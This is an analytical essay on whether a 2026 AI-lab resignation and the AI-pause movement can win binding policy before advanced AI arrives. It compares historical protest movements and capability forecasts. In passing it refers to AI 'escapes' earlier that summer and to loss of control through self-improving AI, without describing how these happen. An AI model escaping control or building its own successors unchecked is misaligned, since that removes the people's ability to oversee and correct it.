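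The strongest candidate for a real effect of the resignation is the safety-testing bill, which would let federal regulators demand tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the resignation brought Cruz together with John Thune, a fellow Republican, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. This was a notable change for Cruz, who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. But the report appeared only four days after the resignation, and senators seldom negotiate such a bill that quickly, so the drafting had probably begun earlier. The same report says that more than 150 AI bills went through one recent Congress and none became law. This bill has more powerful sponsors than most, but that record is a reason not to count its introduction as a policy change.

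Amodei replied directly to Coxon, writing "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and called for the industry to slow down. paddo described the plan that accompanied the reply as one to keep building. That can be consistent with the call to slow down, since Amodei wants slower development but opposes a pause.

It is harder to tell whether the resignation led to the White House accord. Days before the resignation, Trump administration officials had persuaded the G20 countries to endorse light regulation, and President Trump was stressing the race with China. Three weeks after it, the administration signed an agreement on safety with six companies. The change suggests that the resignation had some influence, but a voluntary accord also suits a government that doesn't want binding rules. Records of when the talks began would help. If the talks started in August, the resignation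 can at most have sped them up.

Analysts can estimate how likely each outcome was without the resignation. Suppose someone thinks the accord had a 40% chance without it and a 60% chance with it. The resignation then added 20 of the 60 percentage points, so it deserves about a third of the credit. People will choose different numbers, but writing them down keeps anyone from crediting the resignation with the whole accord.

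The length of a training delay is a poor measure of the time it gains. Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks. A delay at one company postpones those capabilities only if that company would have reached them first or if its rivals depend on its progress. It also matters less if pretraining isn't what limits the pace. At that ratio, gaining one year would take 14 to 21 years of such delays. Delays by every leading company would presumably gain more per week, which is one reason campaigners ask for rules that bind them all.

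In the time test, this delay adds two or three days to the time left. Even if the resignation caused the whole delay, that is far less than the months or years a movement needs to grow.

### How quickly attention fades

Interest in an issue can last much longer than interest in the post that made it famous. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, and *Did the 2026 heatwaves move public opinion?* (Akehurst, 2026) applies it to climate change. In this cycle, an issue worries only experts and activists until it suddenly alarms the public. People demand action, then notice the costs or get bored, and attention moves elsewhere. In Akehurst's account, climate rose to prominence in Britain and Europe from 2018 and lost attention sharply around the start of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine in 2022. That surge lasted about four years, compared with a few days for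 Coxon's posts.

The two leading accounts of the window for action disagree about how long it lasts. About a week after the resignation, Fournes urged people to drop everything and act over "days, not weeks or months". In late November, Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, described a shift in attitudes that was still cascading. Fournes's timescale was right for the posts, but the accord came after three weeks and the training delay after twelve, so people could still influence policy after the first burst. Wiblin's claim needs more evidence, because only about 1% of midterm voters said AI had driven their vote. Wiblin also concedes that most people who think AI is advancing too fast don't yet treat it as extremely important.

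Weekly search data for October and November would allow a direct test of whether public interest lasted. An analyst should track searches for Coxon's name separately from searches for broader terms such as "AI extinction" and "AI safety". Searches for the name will probably fade fastest. If searches for the broader terms settle well above their level in June, before the summer's escapes, the public has kept some interest. Using August as the baseline would hide part of the rise because the escapes had already attracted attention.

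Google Trends sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100, so a huge peak in September could reduce every other week to one or two, where a doubling of interest would be hard to distinguish from rounding. Analysts can avoid this by downloading October and November separately, along with a steady search term for comparison. The data can also jump for unclear reasons. The figures for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose abruptly on 5 June 2025 and fell back as abruptly on 2 August. Changes that sharp may come from how Google collects or classifies searches, so analysts should check them against counts of news stories.

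New events also complicate the estimate, because the accord, the midterms and the training delay could each have produced a fresh peak. Fitting one smooth curve through all of them would make several short bursts look like a slow decline in interest in the resignation. Counts of posts on X are a poor substitute for search data, since Wiblin reports that bot farms there produce many posts in favour of the AI race.

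### Signs that a burst has become a movement

The most informative sign of lasting mobilisation is whether the same people keep taking part. Suppose one group signs up 5,000 people in September, of whom 200 attend something in October, 40 in November and 8 in December. Another signs up 1,000, of whom 100, 80 and 70 attend in those months. By December the second group has almost nine times as many active members. The October walkout and the November march in London can provide this evidence only if organisers recorded who came. At the next protest, organisers could ask people when they first attended one and whether they have been to another since.

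New organisations are another sign of lasting mobilisation, provided that they do more than announce themselves. Humans in Control, which wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election, began in January 2026, so the resignation didn't prompt it. On 17 November, Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed a membership group called Firebell. Members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then recruit others, possibly with a leaderboard of who brought in whom. Records of who recruited whom would measure person-to-person spread directly. If each member recruits 0.8 others on average, membership grows from 1,000 founders to about 5,000 and then stops, but if each recruits 1.2, it keeps growing until few willing people are left. In late November, Firebell was still a draft on which Grace was seeking comments.

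Existing organisations also need the capacity to take on newcomers. In the spring, Transformer criticised people worried about extinction for sounding the alarm before they had a broad coalition to channel it. The groups that had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* were a coalition on paper, but endorsing it didn't give them more people to answer volunteers' emails. In the week after the resignation, Fournes described the groups as "capacity constrained". If 10,000 people offer help in a week and a group can brief only 500, most of the others will have lost interest before anyone replies. A group can detect this loss by recording how long newcomers wait and how many ever take part.

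An organisation's funding indicates whether it can keep its staff after the news moves on. Before the resignation, a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* noted that PauseAI had enough money only until October. Fournes then reported a donation that would extend this by two months. On 25 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's posts, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" and wanted more money within weeks. Gates used to run Humans in Control and gathered the article's material from groups that want donations, so the assessment isn't neutral. Still, it suggests that the September burst of attention had not solved the groups' money problems.

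Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the movement's major funders, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If a campaign slows the industry, their investments could lose value, leaving them with less to give. Thousands of small monthly donations would be a safer source of money, and because donors can stop in any month, cancellations would also show how quickly support was fading.

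Downs's cycle suggests that a burst can matter even if no movement follows, because institutions created at the peak keep working after the public loses interest. The White House accord will soon test this, since its deadlines run to 31 January, almost five months after Coxon's posts. If the companies appoint auditors with real access to their models, the accord will have outlasted the attention around it. If the deadlines pass without action and nobody outside the movement objects, the companies will have learned that they can wait for public alarm to fade.

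## Estimating how long movements take to change policy

The policy lag is the time from a movement's peak to the first binding change. Forecasters can estimate it using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to guide a forecast. The five cases here are the nuclear freeze campaign, the 2012 website blackout against two US piracy bills, the school climate strikes, the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, and the opposition to AI data centres.

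| Movement | First public call | Peak | First binding change | Call to peak | Peak to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear freeze | 1980 | 12 June 1982 | US-Soviet treaty scrapping a class of missiles, December 1987 | About 2 years | 5½ years |
| Blackout against SOPA and PIPA | September 2010 | 18 January 2012 | None, but Congress shelved both bills on 20 January 2012 | 16 months | 2 days |
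| School climate strikes | 20 August 2018 | 20 September 2019 | German climate law, December 2019 | 13 months | 3 months |
| George Floyd protests | 26 May 2020 | 6 June 2020 | New York law opening police disciplinary records, 12 June 2020 | 11 days | 6 days |
| Opposition to AI data centres | 2023 or earlier | Not yet clear | Local refusals by 2025, then a statewide pause in New York in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

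The average of the last column would be meaningless, because shelving a bill and signing a treaty between superpowers are such different outcomes. A forecaster should compare only outcomes of the same kind.

Movements also grew to their peaks at different speeds. The freeze campaign's first national conference drew about 300 people in March 1981, and its rally in New York drew about a million 15 months later. The George Floyd protests spread from Minneapolis to nearly 550 places in 11 days, and about half a million people marched on 6 June alone.

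The climate strikes show that early growth can be a poor guide to later growth. Greta Thunberg sat alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and by 15 March 2019 organisers counted about 1.4 million strikers worldwide. That is one doubling every ten days, a rate that would have put everyone on Earth on strike by late July. Growth instead slowed to about one doubling every four months, with about four million people taking part on 20 September.

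### Did the 1982 rally make the superpowers step back?

The organisers of the October walkout present the nuclear freeze as their model. According to Irreplaceable, experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

The dates don't support this as a claim about the rally. President Reagan proposed the "zero option" in November 1981, seven months before the rally. It offered to cancel new American missiles in western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles of that type. In May 1982, a month before the rally, he also proposed talks on cutting long-range weapons.

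After the rally, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union got worse for more than a year. American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. The two countries signed their first treaty of the period in December 1987, almost three years after Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader.

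There is better evidence that the wider peace movement influenced policy. History News Network describes the zero option as a response to criticism on the streets of Europe, and says Reagan announced it at an hour chosen to reach a European audience. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department chuckled as he told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from "your banners". The administration adopted the protesters' position to weaken them, but the 1987 treaty put much the same idea into effect. Burt may have been joking, and the banners belonged to European protesters, who were not campaigning for the American freeze.

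Historians and politicians disagree about what caused the later treaties. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) gives the freeze much of the credit and argues that Soviet leaders embraced it, halting their own nuclear tests to show they were serious. George Bush instead credited Reagan's military build-up with ending the Cold War, according to an essay published by ZNetwork. He said that if Americans had listened to the "nuclear freezers", "we'd still have the Cold War today".

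Reagan took a softer tone towards Moscow in January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took power. This counts against explanations that rely entirely on Gorbachev. But the movement is only one possible cause of the change, since an election was coming and the confrontations of late 1983 had frightened officials on both sides. The five and a half years in the table are therefore the time it took to reach a treaty that the movement may have helped bring about, and its contribution could be small.

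Congress responded sooner, but its response was not binding. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, less than a year after the rally, and three weeks later voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. Wittner notes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 presidential platform. They lost 49 of the 50 states that year, though mostly for other reasons.

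Support for the freeze was also conditional. The day after voters in several states backed it in November 1982, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) conceded that the idea appealed to the public. But it cited two decades of polls in which Americans opposed any arms agreement that would leave their country weaker than the Soviet Union. Support for an AI pause may depend on China in the same way. Pollsters could test this by asking half their respondents about a pause by American companies alone and the other half about a pause that China also joins.

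### Blocking a decision is faster than making a rule

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) would have let the US government seek court orders to cut foreign piracy websites off from American search engines and payment companies. Campaigners had opposed an earlier version since September 2010. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia replaced its English-language pages with a protest message, and thousands of other sites joined the blackout. About 162 million people saw Wikipedia's message, many of them outside the United States, and more than eight million (one in 20) used it to look up their representatives in Congress. Jacob Coxon's posts drew a similar number of views, but he didn't give the public a similar task.

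The evidence that the protest caused the retreat is unusually strong. Several senators who had sponsored PIPA abandoned it on the day of the blackout, and the leaders of both chambers shelved the bills two days later. But the White House had already objected to parts of the bills on 14 January, so they had less political support than it appeared. Google also supported the protest, whereas a campaign to limit AI would be seeking such help from websites whose owners build AI.

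Blocking a bill is easier than passing one because the bill has to fail at only one stage. Suppose a law needs approval from two committees, two chambers and the president, and each independently has a 70% chance of approving it. The law would pass only 17% of the time. A treaty is harder still because it needs two-thirds of the Senate and the agreement of other governments. Campaigners for limits on AI benefited from this difference in 2025, when the Senate rejected the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

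A pending decision gives protesters a deadline, but they can still lose. Millions of people marched against the planned invasion of Iraq on 15 February 2003, and the invasion began less than five weeks later. In July 2017, many of the websites that had opposed SOPA held another day of protest to save the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The regulator repealed the rules that December.

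New rules usually take longer, but the George Floyd protests produced some within days of their peak. In New York, a bill to open police disciplinary records had been stuck for years. The legislature passed it on 9 June 2020, three days after the protests peaked, and the governor signed it on 12 June. Colorado introduced and enacted a broader police reform in under three weeks. Both states had legislative majorities willing to act, and New York's bill was already drafted.

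The same protests achieved much less nationally. The House passed a policing bill in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never passed it. President Biden's executive order of May 2022 covered federal officers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An analyst who looked only at New York would record a lag of six days, but Congress has still not passed a binding law after more than six years.

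The choice of outcome matters just as much for the climate strikes. Germany's cabinet agreed its climate package on the day of the largest strike, and the resulting law took effect three months later. But the governing parties had promised a climate law in early 2018, before Thunberg's first strike, so the protests probably affected the law's timing or contents more than whether there was one. The European Union's climate law came 21 months after the largest strike. Britain adopted its net-zero emissions target in June 2019, three months before that strike, so its lag is negative. Anyone using the time test therefore has to choose the government and the type of rule in advance.

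### Why opponents of data centres won sooner

People fighting data centres have won far more binding decisions than people worried about extinction. Data Center Watch tracks these disputes. Its early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reported that Data Center Watch's count had reached 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. The count therefore doubled in less than three months, though more thorough searching may explain part of the rise.

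Their results grew too. According to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The first quarter of 2026 nearly matched that total, with 75 projects worth $130 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called that quarter a structural shift rather than a temporary spike. In the second quarter, the figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The fall doesn't refute the claim of a structural shift, since a few huge projects can dominate a quarter's total, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the record quarter.

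Many of these victories came before polls turned against data centres in early 2026. A council only needs to hear from its own residents, so a movement can win local decisions well before it has a national majority.

Local networks probably helped. Neighbours who oppose a project often know one another from schools, churches or work, so someone deciding whether to attend a meeting may know several people who are going. Complex contagion spreads best under these conditions. Researchers could test this by comparing turnout at council hearings in towns with many local associations and in similar towns with few.

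The local harms of data centers are also easy to see. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and lost green space, and in a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Lichtenberg, 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. A household can check whether its bill has risen since last year, but it can't check the risk of extinction in the same way. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. If that is right, turnout at council meetings partly reflects concern about AI itself, though a resident who wants lower bills may be satisfied when the developer agrees to pay for its own power.

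Residents' biggest advantage in fighting a data centre may be that the developer can't build without a permit. Officials can usually refuse the project or pause new applications, whereas the parents who blocked the road outside the school found that their council had no power over it. A US company generally needs no government permission to train a more powerful model, so opponents of training have to get a new rule passed before officials can refuse anything. The licences that the Future of Life Institute wants would let officials refuse, but the law creating them would first face the longer lag.

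Local governments have begun to restrict data centres before developers arrive. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month pause on new data centres in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and a one-year pause in Superior, Wisconsin, after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town. Independence County, Arkansas, where nobody had proposed a data centre, banned new ones through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

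States moved more slowly. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide pauses in early 2026, and Maine's failed by one vote in the House. By June, New York's legislature had passed a one-year ban on permits (Industrial Info Resources, 2026), and a year-long statewide pause was in place by September. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, also moved to pause or restrict new projects that summer.

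*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres outright. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Campaigners often choose where to put a measure on the ballot, so opponents' 40 wins out of 41 don't mean 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

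Data center construction is booming despite this opposition. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *Data Center Report*, put construction spending at $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. They counted 116 projects that broke ground in those six months, about as many as the 120 that opponents blocked or delayed. Some delayed projects will go ahead later, and some may appear in both quarterly counts. Construction Dive (2026) found that the number of planned and operating projects nearly tripled between March and August.

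A company that loses in one county can build in another, possibly with little effect on when it trains its next model. To estimate the effect on AI progress, an analyst would need to follow each blocked project and record whether its owner found another site, how many months that took and how much computing power the owner lost. The total value of blocked projects doesn't include this information. Data Center Watch also has a commercial reason to emphasise these disputes, because it sells reports on them. It gives more prominence to successful opposition than to projects that went ahead despite protests.

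### When opponents organise too

A growing movement gives its opponents a reason to organise, which can delay policy change. From the spring of 1982, the Reagan administration ran an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. In March 1983, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against missiles. It gave people afraid of nuclear war a reason to support new weapons research instead of a freeze.

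Data centres have drawn a similar response. Levy reported that the opposition had brought President Trump to the industry's defence (*Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, 2026). Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, 2026).

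The AI industry also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs on both sides spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

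Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York State's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the industry didn't gain a supporter, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

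After that primary, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Candidates in both parties had discovered that linking opponents to data centres could hurt them. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes a Republican in Wisconsin running advertisements against "data center David Crowley". In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat, although Leading the Future's affiliates had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham.

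Super PACs can inflate their success rates by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A success rate should therefore cover only races that independent forecasters rated as close before the super PAC began spending on them.

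Loss totals can also mislead. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race. AI groups spent about $6 million on losing Republicans in five Senate races, and Republicans lost control of Congress that night, so many of those candidates would probably have lost without any argument about AI. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that positions on data centres consistently decide elections, which fits the 1% of voters who said AI drove their vote.

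The spending could still delay laws by frightening legislators, even if it wins few elections. Election results won't reveal whether a legislator dropped an AI bill to avoid an expensive primary. Researchers could look for this effect in 2027 by comparing how many AI bills state legislators introduce where the industry spent heavily and in similar states where it didn't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

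### Why famous movements mislead

All five movements in the table are well known because they became large. Most campaigns never do, and leaving them out produces survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that survived. Suppose 100 campaigns begin, ten eventually win a binding rule, and five of those ten take less than three years. Someone who studies only the winners would give a new campaign a 50% chance of winning within three years, when the correct figure is 5%.

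A fairer reference class would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. A sample in which every movement has its own Wikipedia article is biased toward movements that became well known. A researcher could instead take every national campaign that a newspaper mentioned in January 2015 and follow each one for ten years. Campaigns that are still running at the end should stay in the data as unfinished, because dropping them would remove many of the slowest cases.

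Histories also tend to date the start of movements too late. Randall Forsberg first presented the nuclear freeze proposal in 1979, a year before the campaign's usual starting date, and the Senate had passed a nonbinding resolution in 1970 urging both superpowers to stop developing strategic weapons. Tens of thousands of students joined a climate strike in November 2015, almost three years before Thunberg's. Activists had organised under the name Black Lives Matter since 2013, so the movement took seven years, rather than 11 days, to reach its June 2020 peak.

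The choice of start date also affects estimates for the movement to limit AI. If it began with Coxon's resignation, it was three months old in early December 2026. But in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, so the movement is at least three years and eight months old. The later date makes its growth look much faster. A forecaster should count from the earliest public demand for roughly the same policy, then check how much the answer changes when counting from the first large protest instead.

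Once a mass movement has peaked, a rough starting estimate is a 10% chance that a binding US law limiting AI development passes within six months, 25% that it takes six months to three years, 25% that it takes longer, and 40% that no such law ever passes. These are judgements based on very few cases. If Congress already has a finished bill and a majority willing to pass it, New York's six days are a reason to raise the 10%. The freeze resolution is a reason to raise the 40% if legislators respond with nonbinding statements.

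## Comparing the time needed with AI capability forecasts

The time test also requires an estimate of when AI will have the capability that a law is meant to control. In late 2026, some forecasters expected that capability in 2027, while others thought AI would change society over decades.

### What forecasters expect to arrive

Forecasts can differ by years because forecasters have different capabilities in mind. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

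The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Google DeepMind's founders instead forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In November 2026, Shane Legg provisionally gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar of human-level ability across the full range of thinking, and proposes an "Einstein test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In October 2026, Hassabis shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis cuts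 AGI timeline to two to three years*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the date as 2028 or 2029.

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, asks when somebody will announce a general AI system that passes a fixed list of tests. One test is assembling a complicated model car. An AI could take over AI research without being able to do that, so the Metaculus date may be too late a deadline for people worried about recursive self-improvement. The date also changes as users revise their forecasts, so an analyst should record the day they looked it up.

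The slowest forecasts are about AI's effects more than its abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt a technology and adapt to it.

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
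| Mowshowitz | The same | Slightly under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | AI that thinks as well as a typical person | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human thinking | 2028 or 2029 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | An economy transformed by AI | Over decades |

Averaging these dates would make no sense, because the forecasts are for different events and several could be right. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still not transform hospitals until the 2040s. The relevant row depends on the harm a campaign is meant to prevent. For loss of control, it is the Superhuman AI Researcher row, because such a system could build its own successors.

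### Why some dates moved closer

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the AI Futures Project's earliest forecast, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole team expected one to arrive in 2027. The main reason for the change was an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, although it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

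Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

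Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A forecast that moves by a year because of this one report could move back.

METR's better-known evidence is its measure of how long a task AI can complete. Testers time people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

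The doubling rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, an error of 2.3 times would shift a forecast by only about five months.

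A bigger problem is deciding how long a task AI must be able to complete before it could replace a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would. Requiring a working year instead of a working month makes the forecast date about 14 months later. Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

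### Reasons to expect slower change

AI does much worse on the work that companies give it than on benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from METR's chart that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The task length is only about 12 minutes when estimated from OpenAI's records of its own staff's AI use, and about nine minutes when estimated from Google's. The gap might be smaller if some of the real tasks were impossible for anyone, or if Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, is far ahead. But neither obviously explains a more than hundredfold difference.

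Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its code. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Forecasters would reach different conclusions about the company depending on which statement they relied on.

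Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI rapidly speeds up the parts of research it does well, but its weak intuition and creativity limit the rest, as do the people who allocate computing power. METR's latest tests give this some support. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, a result that did not surprise Kapoor.

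AI could automate AI research without causing an explosion in capabilities. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling of progress at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do the research, but as weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments.

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years,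 AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. A ratio taken from six-month predictions may not hold over several years, but this range is wide even though the leaders' past predictions were only slightly too optimistic.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised this to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, a new model had already reached around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities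 (again)* (2026) that the forecast looked much too cautious.

### From a forecast to a deadline

A movement's deadline is the last date on which a law can still prevent the harm, and it can come before the capability does. If a licensing agency needs a year to hire inspectors, its law has to pass a year before the capability arrives. A company might also use an automated researcher privately for months before anyone outside knew it existed. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains such a system soon, China could probably steal the recipe, so a law passed after training might protect much less than one passed before.

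The deadline can also come later. If a shortage of computing power slows progress, as Davidson thinks it might, governments could have years to act after AI automates research. They could have even longer to deal with job losses, which depend on how quickly employers adopt AI. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when a system exists from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A campaign to prevent extinction has to succeed before the point of no return, which nobody can observe directly.

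Analysts should also check whether a forecast assumes regulation. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so analysts can compare them directly with the time a movement needs. If a forecast gives a later date because it expects new laws, using that date would count the movement's success twice.

Three deadlines cover most of the disagreement. The end of 2027 fits the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Legg, and the end of 2029 fits Hassabis's. The end of 2035 fits the forecasts of people who expect serious bottlenecks, though Narayanan and Kapoor would allow longer. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

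### How long growth takes

If participation keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

*months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current participants)*

Growing from 5,000 participants to a million takes about 7.6 doublings, and growing to 12 million, roughly the number required by the 3.5% rule in the United States, takes about 11.2. If participation doubles every three months, it would reach a million in about 23 months and 12 million in about 34.

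The best available US count is the October walkout, which probably drew between 1,200 and 12,000 people. British turnout doesn't count towards a US law, but it shows how uncertain crowd figures are even for a single march. Anadolu Agency reported "hundreds" of people at PauseAI's London march on 21 November, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about a thousand. Replacing the assumed 5,000 with the two ends of the walkout estimate gives these times in months:

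| Participants now | Target | Doubling every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 1 million | 10 | 29 | 58 |
| 5,000 | 1 million | 8 | 23 | 46 |
| 12,000 | 1 million | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| 1,200 | 12 million | 13 | 40 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 12 million | 11 | 34 | 67 |
| 12,000 | 12 million | 10 | 30 | 60 |

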